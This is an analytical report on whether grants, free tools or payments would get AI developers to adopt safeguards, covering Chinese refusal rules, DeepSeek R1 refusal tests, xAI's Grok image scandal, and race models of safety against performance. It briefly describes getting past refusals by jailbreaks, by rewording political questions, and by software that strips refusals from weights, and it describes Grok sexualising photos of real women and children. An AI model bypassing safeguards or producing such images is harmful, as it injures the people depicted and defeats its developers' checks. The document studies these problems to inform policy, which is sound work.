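Chinese developers have to restrict political content, so their models allow a comparison between something the law demands and something it mostly doesn't. A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets limits on how often public chatbots refuse questions. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, most of them political or discriminatory. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

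These are demanding targets, although the developer writes the questions itself. To meet them, a company needs people who can collect examples, train the model on them and check that it doesn't refuse too much. Basic refusal training for weapons or fraud requires the same skills, but the rules place less emphasis on those subjects. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says the rules are meant to address political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

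The results for DeepSeek's R1 model seem to fit. In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models, tested R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The model refused about 85% of them. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published that September, found that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the study.

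The two figures aren't comparable, because CAISI used a jailbreak and Promptfoo's 85% is for plain prompts. They therefore don't show that DeepSeek can make a model refuse when it wants to and doesn't care about malicious requests. Promptfoo also found the political refusals easy to get around, for instance by rewording a question so that it no longer mentioned China, so R1's political restrictions would probably have done badly against a determined tester too.

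Without a jailbreak, the gap looks smaller. In Nous Research's test, R1 refused about as often as Claude Sonnet 4, and the unmodified DeepSeek model in Sokhansanj's study refused about 61% of unsafe prompts. The prompts, graders and perhaps model versions differed, so 85% against 61% is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests the developer trained its model to refuse both kinds of request and put more effort into the political kind.

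A developer's ability to make its model refuse political questions carries over to some harmful requests more than others. Political questions often contain a telltale name or date, and so do some crude requests for harm. A developer that has built a process for refusing political questions can use it for these requests with little extra work, so if its model helps with an openly announced fraud, the developer has probably chosen not to do that work. Making refusals survive jailbreaks is a separate skill. R1's weak political refusals show that DeepSeek lacked this skill, or at least did not apply it, even where the law gave it a strong reason to. Judging borderline questions about viruses requires a biologist, and experience with political questions does not replace that expertise.

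The same caution applies within a single subject. GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious hacking requests show that Z.ai could train fairly robust refusals about hacking by mid-2026, but not that it could have trained the model to recognise an attacker who states no purpose.

### Filters that stay on the company's servers

Another complication is that some restrictions are outside the model. DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Software on DeepSeek's hosted service checks each exchange against a list of risky keywords and sends any that match to another model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether they are dangerous. The paper rates R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filter.

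People who download R1 get the model without the filter. DeepSeek advised anyone who offers the model to others to add a similar system, but it can't make them. Testing the weights therefore understates how careful DeepSeek is with its own users, while testing the service makes the downloaded model look safer than it is. CAISI tested both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models from the weights.

Users of DeepSeek's own app saw answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings appear and then vanish, which suggests that a separate filter removed them. A high rate of political refusals on the app would therefore be weak evidence that DeepSeek had trained the model to refuse.

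The filter is good evidence that DeepSeek was able to do more safety work than its weights alone suggest. It had the staff to build one and a model that could act as the judge. The Chinese rules apply to services for the public in China, not to weights downloaded in other countries, so DeepSeek had a legal reason to safeguard its service but not the weights. It may also have thought that any safeguard shipped with the weights was futile, since users could leave it out. The evidence is consistent with either motive, but not with a lack of means.

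DeepSeek's article also shows how little it can take to get a developer to disclose safety information. When the company released R1 in January 2025, it published very little about the model's safety. During peer review, the journal's referees asked for more, and the version that appeared in September contained a long safety section with test results. The referees' only power over DeepSeek was to recommend rejection, but the company evidently wanted the publication enough to do some tests and write them up, and it didn't need a grant to do so.

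### Regulators and payment companies

The last of the five tests set out earlier is how a developer reacts to an outright demand, and xAI's image tools are a clear case. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok often did so in public replies. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them.

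Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. That day, X said it had introduced measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block such images where they are illegal.

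xAI went from charging for the feature to restricting it in less than a week, without help paying for the change. It could have done the same in December. It had also deliberately sold permissiveness, launching a "spicy" mode for its image tool in August 2025. Under the decision rule, xAI looks like C, a developer that declines a safeguard because it would lose users, until a threatened penalty outweighs that loss.

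The change was also incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok again in the following weeks and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when they told it the people had not consented. Either the remaining cases were hard to catch, or xAI did only enough to reduce the pressure and had less reason to continue once press coverage faded.

Payment companies have forced changes on people regulators rarely reach. Civitai is a website where individuals share image generators they have fine-tuned at home, many for sexual content. In May 2025, it banned models that imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. The same month, it lost its card processor, which did not want to support a site with explicit AI-generated material.

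The ban changed what was available on Civitai but not what the makers of the models wanted. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom they depicted. The makers worked to keep those models available. They didn't lack safety tools, and free ones would have made no difference to them. Pressure on a host can make permissive models harder to find, but only as long as other hosts restrict them too.

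## What subsidizing safety methods would change

A subsidy will get a developer to adopt a safety method only if it addresses the developer's reason for not adopting it. Funders can help in at least four ways: publish free methods and tools, give grants tied to adopting a particular safeguard, give money or computing power without conditions, or pay developers more than the safeguard costs them.

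### Four kinds of help

Free methods and tools lower m, the cost in money and staff time, but rarely to zero, because someone still has to adapt the tool to the developer's own model. Suppose a free tool cuts the cost of the safeguard in the four-developer example from 300 to 80, in thousands of dollars. A has 100 to spend, so it can now afford the safeguard. B would give up 130 in total to gain 200, so it adopts the safeguard too. But if staff costs of 150 remain, A still can't afford it, while B just breaks even and adopts it. A tool that is free to download but hard to set up may therefore help the richer developer but not the poorer one.

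A grant of 200 tied to adoption is enough for both A and B, but if the funder pays only after the work is done, A can't start, because it has 100 and needs 300. The funder would have to advance the money and reclaim it if A didn't do the work. It also has to define adoption and verify it. This is easy for published test results but harder for refusal training, since a developer can collect the grant for training a model whose refusals fail against the simplest jailbreak.

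Money given without conditions helps only A. Free computing is harder to pocket than cash, but a developer can still use it to train a more capable model instead of testing the one it has.

To get C to add the safeguard, a funder has to pay 600, which covers the work and the lost revenue that the safeguard's benefits to C don't offset. The public might still gain overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. But A and B would also ask for 600, and the funder can't easily tell that they would have accepted less. Such payments also reward developers for having been permissive, so a company might delay a safeguard in the hope of being paid to add it.

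| Help (thousands of dollars) | A, unable | B, price-sensitive | C, would lose users | D, expects removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tool that leaves a cost of 80 | Adopts | Adopts | Declines | Declines |
| Grant of 200 for adopting, paid in advance | Adopts | Adopts | Declines | Declines |
| Untied grant of 200 | Adopts | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| Payment of 600 for adopting, paid in advance | Adopts, overpaid | Adopts, overpaid | Adopts | Adopts, overpaid |

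D would accept 310, about half of C's price, because it has few users to lose. But the funder would be paying for a safeguard that D expects other people to remove, and if D is right, the subsidy would achieve very little.

The discussion so far has treated adoption as depending only on price, which is a simplification. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the loss of usefulness from a safety measure is an important predictor of its political feasibility, but might not account for most of it. An engineer who wants to add a free classifier may still have to persuade a manager who has little interest in safety.

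### A hundred developers

The value of a subsidy depends heavily on how many developers of each kind there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 developers lack a safeguard, and that 20 are like A, 20 like B, 40 like C and 20 like D.

| Programme | Total cost | Developers that change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied grant of $200,000 to all 100 | $20 million | 20 | $1 million |
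| Safety help worth $200,000, bought in advance for all 100 | $20 million | 40 | $500,000 |
| $200,000 for each developer that adopts | $8 million | 40 | $200,000 |
| $600,000 for each developer that adopts | $60 million | 100 | $600,000 |

In the second programme, the funder might hire testers for every developer and find that 60 never use them. Paying only for adoption avoids that waste and gets the same 40 developers for $8 million. Raising the payment to $600,000 per developer would persuade the other 60 to adopt, but it would add $52 million to the total cost, or about $870,000 for each of them.

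If only ten of the 100 developers would respond to a $200,000 subsidy, buying help for all of them in advance costs $2 million for each one that adopts the safety methods. Paying on adoption still costs $200,000 each. A funder that doesn't know how many developers would respond should therefore prefer to pay on adoption, because a wrong guess then costs it little.

If 30 developers that already have the safeguard can also claim the $200,000, the cheapest programme costs $14 million instead of $8 million, or $350,000 for each developer that adopts the safeguard as a result. Excluding the 30 would save money but penalise them for acting first.

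A free tool costs the same to build however many developers use it. If one cost $2 million and lowered m enough for all 40, it would cost $50,000 per change. Even with ten users, it would match the grant's cost per change. This is a strong reason to prefer tools to grants wherever a tool can do most of the safety work, but a tool can't replace a virologist or shorten an eight-week trial.

Counting the developers who adopt safety methods can mislead, though, because a handful of accounts receive most of the downloads of uncensored models. A programme could persuade 40 conscientious but little-known developers to adopt the methods, yet barely change which models people use if it misses those accounts.

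For some risks, it may be better to pay the developers who supply the underlying models than the firms that build on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider's safety training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only that agency. Competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value it creates.

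An open-weight developer usually collects no fee from people who download its model, so it probably gets back an even smaller share. Since most new fine-tunes start from Alibaba's Qwen, one improvement by Alibaba could reach more models than hundreds of separate grants. Alibaba hardly needs the money, so a funder would have to pay specifically for the improvement. Tsoy's model also covers everyday errors that hurt the firms that make them, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but a firm has much less reason to prevent a customer from harming a stranger than to prevent those errors.

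### Cheaper computing in a race

The 100 developers in the example ignore one another, but real ones may be competing, and a subsidy to one then affects the choices of the rest. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. (The letters in the model have nothing to do with the decision rule or with developers A to D.)

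p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p is the computing a developer uses for performance, and X_s is the computing it uses for safety. The performance it gets is p. A and B measure how productive the two uses of computing are, while α and β measure how fast each result grows with more computing. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The result, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

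Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. With two developers whose performances are p₁ and p₂, the first wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer is harmed. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing makes identical rivals less safe if and only if θ > α/β. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster, s, change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Doubling both kinds of spending then multiplies s by 0.84 if θ = 1.5 and by 1.19 if θ = 0.5. A developer that began with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster would end up at 77% in the first case and 83% in the second.

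So a programme of free computing could help or harm, depending on θ, which Jensen and colleagues do not estimate. They mention one study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which would favour cheap computing. The small safety tax of recent refusal-training methods suggests that θ is low for that kind of work. It may well be higher for hacking, because a more capable model can do more damage by carrying out requests that look like ordinary security work.

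### Subsidizing one rival

A funder could also give cheap computing to only one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the risk of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can stop worrying about speed. A moderate subsidy, however, can increase the risk. The result also depends on the prize being fixed, and a developer that values better performance for its own sake might keep racing even without rivals.

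Subsidizing the follower can reduce safety when the leader is better at producing performance. Jensen and colleagues tried halving the price of computing for one of two rivals, one of which was twice as productive as the other. When safety and performance conflicted strongly, subsidizing the leader was safer, because subsidizing the follower narrowed the gap between them and gave both more reason to cut corners. When the conflict was strongest, subsidizing neither was best. Subsidizing the follower was better when the two goals hardly conflicted and either developer could cause a disaster.

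In this model, a funder should often subsidize the less careful developer. In one example, one rival thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does, and subsidizing the less careful rival was safer at every value of θ in the comparison. The less careful rival cuts safety under competitive pressure, and an advantage in the race relieves some of that pressure. The careful rival cuts safety less when it falls behind. With other numbers, subsidizing the careful rival was better at high θ. It was also reliably better when the other rival thought safety was trivially easy, provided that only the winner of the race could cause a disaster.

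The researchers checked these patterns by computer for many selected values but did not prove them. Developers in the model also can't drop out. The model's biggest limitation here is that many smaller developers are not racing to win anything. For example, a student who fine-tunes Qwen for role-play doesn't put pressure on OpenAI. The warning about helping followers applies much better to Z.ai or Moonshot, which trail the leaders by months and compete for some of the same customers.

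The effect of a subsidy also depends on the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a threshold. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few rivals, because firms then put some of them into safety. Dziuda suggests combining support with policies that limit the number of competitors. A general programme of computing credits for followers could instead bring more firms into the race.

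### Cheaper safety methods in the same race

Cheaper computing helps developers improve both safety and performance, whereas a better safety method raises A in the equation for s and doesn't directly improve performance. Developers can still respond to a higher A by moving computing from safety to performance, which offsets some of the safety gain.

A hypothetical example shows how much the difference can matter. Two identical rivals have α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5, B = 1 and A = 33.6. A unit of computing costs 1% of the prize, and a disaster costs each developer half the prize. The equations of Jensen and colleagues give the starting point in the table, and the other rows show where the rivals end up after each change.

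| | Computing spent on safety | Computing spent on performance | Chance that each developer causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.7% |
| Computing at half price | 6.2 | 12.2 | 7.2% |
| Safety methods twice as productive | 2.1 | 8.2 | 4.7% |

When computing gets cheaper, each developer more than doubles the amount it uses for safety, but the risk still goes up. A funder that measured only safety spending would wrongly think the programme had worked. Better safety methods reduce the risk, even though each developer then uses less computing for safety. The risk would have fallen further, to 3.4%, if the developers had not changed their spending. By pursuing performance, they lose about two fifths of the possible reduction.

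Developers could also offset the entire safety gain. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a 2022 model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, asks readers to imagine a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align with human values. Every company learns the method, but a few years later their products are as risky as before because each company used the gain to build something more capable. The group compares this to seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which encourage some people to take more risks. Those devices usually still make people somewhat safer, whereas competition can remove the whole benefit of a safety method. In rare versions of the model, total risk rises, but the group considers the assumptions behind that result restrictive.

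A developer already at its performance boundary, where going further would be prohibitively expensive, can't trade safety for more performance. Better safety methods then always reduce risk, unless they lead researchers to technologies that move the boundary. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety improvements may be most useful to developers that care little about safety, because those developers have already pushed performance as far as they can. More careful developers have held some performance back and may release it once they feel safer.

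This is fairly encouraging for free tools aimed at people who modify models. The capability of a home-made fine-tune comes mostly from the model it was built on, and a free refusal check wouldn't let its maker build a much more capable one. A company like Z.ai has more room to respond by releasing riskier features. It kept its most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, and might offer them to everyone if it had a better filter.

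The effect of outside safety work also depends on when it arrives. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a simple case where a laboratory first fixes its capabilities and its own safety work, and outsiders then add more safety work. The laboratory cannot respond, so none of the added safety is offset. A hosting company that adds a classifier to a finished model comes close to this case. But developers will eventually learn to expect such help and plan around it, so a permanent programme may achieve less per dollar than unexpected help.

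A subsidy that gets the leading laboratories to do more safety work may still leave a high risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that initially put 5% of their computing into safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Forcing all three to put 25% into safety lowers that chance only to 53.6%. In the model, five times the computing makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast, and the laboratories continue to race. Setting the same limit on the share of computing each laboratory can use for capability research lowers the chance to 4.1%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, and the scenario doesn't include smaller developers.

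### Rewards and penalties

A tied grant rewards safe behaviour. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies whether penalties would work better, using a model of a race that lasts many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost and advance one step per round. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and advance faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

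With a large prize and an unsafe speed of 1.5 steps, the model's results fall into three ranges, depending on the probability of disaster. Above 78%, developers choose safety on their own. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone because the extra speed is worth the risk. Between those values, developers would be better off as a group if they were all safe, but the race leads most of them to be unsafe. Rewards or penalties are useful only in this middle range.

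In the model, developers impose the incentives on each other. A safe developer can penalize an unsafe one by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or reward another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff to speed it up. Either action slows the developer that takes it. A penalty heavy enough to stop an unsafe rival completely makes safety the stronger strategy throughout the middle range. But penalties can slow useful development where the risk is low. Han and colleagues report that in several scenarios rewards kept developers safe, increased their speed and avoided this over-regulation.

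The reward in this model is speed, which developers give up by being safe. A free classifier does not make up for that lost speed. Help that includes faster access to computing or customers would be closer to the model's reward, and it might lead a developer like C to do more safety work. However, the reward goes only to developers already seen to be safe, so it corresponds to a subsidy paid on adoption, and it depends on someone being able to tell who is safe.

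### An experiment with human players

The race models assume that developers calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people.

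In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe.

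| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe, from the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People at 10%, a group added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups. Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. Participants' appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

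The rival's previous move was a better predictor. Among people who had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). So part of the apparent reaction to rivals may reflect differences between pairs.

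The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded people's first choices. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations found no clear effect of position.

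Fernández Domingos and Han say they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant also had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show what would happen with less competition. No group was given a cheaper way to be safe, so the results are only indirectly relevant to subsidies. If developers copy a rival's risky choices, persuading one of them to adopt a safeguard could make the next more willing, and a tied grant would be worth more than its effect on its recipients alone would suggest. An experiment that made Safe cheaper for one player in each pair could test this for a few thousand pounds.

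*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that followers don't always take more risks. In its model of rivalry between states, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Many smaller AI developers are in a different position, because they can download a model nearly as capable as the leading ones without having to catch up on their own.

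### Who uses free safety tools

Several organisations already give safety tools away. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are downloadable models that classify requests and answers. ROOST, a nonprofit, develops free software for teams that deal with harmful content online. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Anthropic publishes Petri, which uses one model to probe another for bad behaviour. Data for training models to refuse requests, such as STAR-1 and the Allen Institute's prompts, is also free.

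Outsiders can't easily tell whether smaller developers use any of this. Download counts are as poor a guide here as they are for uncensored models. A developer can run a classifier such as Llama Guard on its own servers without mentioning it, and outsiders won't know about a test in Inspect unless the developer reports the result. Even a list of users would not show whether they had no classifier before or replaced one they were paying for.

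Model cards provide some indirect evidence. Hugging Face offers a free template with a section on risks, a very simple safety tool, but most developers leave that section out and most of the rest copy theirs. The warm reactions in the *RiskRAG* study suggest that help tailored to a particular model may work better than a blank form, although people who praise a tool may not use it regularly.

Uncensored models surged after software automated the removal of refusals, which suggests that people who modify models respond to convenience. Removing refusals had never cost much money, so the software mainly reduced the time and skill required. Equally convenient software for checking and repairing a fine-tune's refusals might also spread quickly among people who want their models to refuse, but it is unclear how many people who modify models want that.

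None of this measures how many smaller developers use Llama Guard, Inspect or the other tools. A survey could estimate this, though developers that use safety tools would probably be more likely to respond. Usage records from the tools would be more reliable, but users would have to agree to share them. Neither source would show what the developers would have done without the free tools.

### A trial of free help

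A randomised trial could show what subsidies would change. A funder would list small developers that have recently released a chat model, randomly offer them different kinds of help, and compare what they release next. The tools are already public, so nobody would have to withhold them from the comparison group. The trial would randomise what currently takes money or attention, such as having an engineer set up the tools.

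| Offer | What it would show if adoption rises |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline for the other groups |
| A report on how the developer's own model handles harmful requests | Some developers didn't know about the problem |
| Untied cash | Some wanted the safeguard and couldn't pay |
| The same sum, paid in advance for adopting the safeguard | Any rise beyond the cash group's comes from price-sensitive developers |
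| An engineer who installs the safeguard free of charge | Staff time or skill was the obstacle |
| A payment well above cost | Some would lose users or revenue, and have a price |

The groups given cash should also receive the report. Otherwise, a developer that had never heard of the problem would look unwilling to address it. Developers that turn down free installation could be offered a more durable safeguard, such as a version of their base model trained on filtered data. Those that accept it probably turned down the ordinary safeguard because they thought it was futile.

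The trial has to test the models that developers release and not only count who accepts. Independent testers, who don't know which developer received which offer, should measure at least the following:

- how often the model complies with openly harmful requests, with and without public jailbreaks
- how often it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous
- how capable it is, in case the developer spent the savings on performance
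- how many users it gains or loses in the following months, which estimates r
- how soon someone uploads a copy without the safeguard, and how many people download that copy
- whether the developer's next release still has the safeguard after the help has ended

The comparison should include every developer that was offered free help, whether or not it accepted. Developers that accept are likely to be more careful anyway, so counting only them would make almost any tool look effective.

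If 10% of developers would adopt the safeguard without help and 25% with it, a trial with about 100 developers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The six groups would need about 600 developers in total. If help raised adoption only to 15%, each group would need nearly 700, and there might not be enough suitable developers. A first trial might therefore compare just three groups: no offer, the report alone, and the report with free installation.

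Basic refusal training needs little computing, so most of the money would go to engineers and testing, and the untied cash would be modest. Using a cheap safeguard also limits what the trial could show, because developers that accept help with it may still be unable to afford expert red-teaming.

A developer that receives a useful set-up guide may share it with others or post it publicly. That would be good for safety but would make the groups look more alike, so the trial should put members of the same collective in the same group. Developers may also take more care than usual if they know someone will test their next model, which is a reason to keep testing their releases after the programme ends.

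Z.ai, Mistral and xAI are too few and too different for a randomised trial of subsidies. A funder could instead publicly offer each company something specific, such as paying an outside laboratory to test its next model for dangerous capabilities before release, on condition that the company publishes the results.
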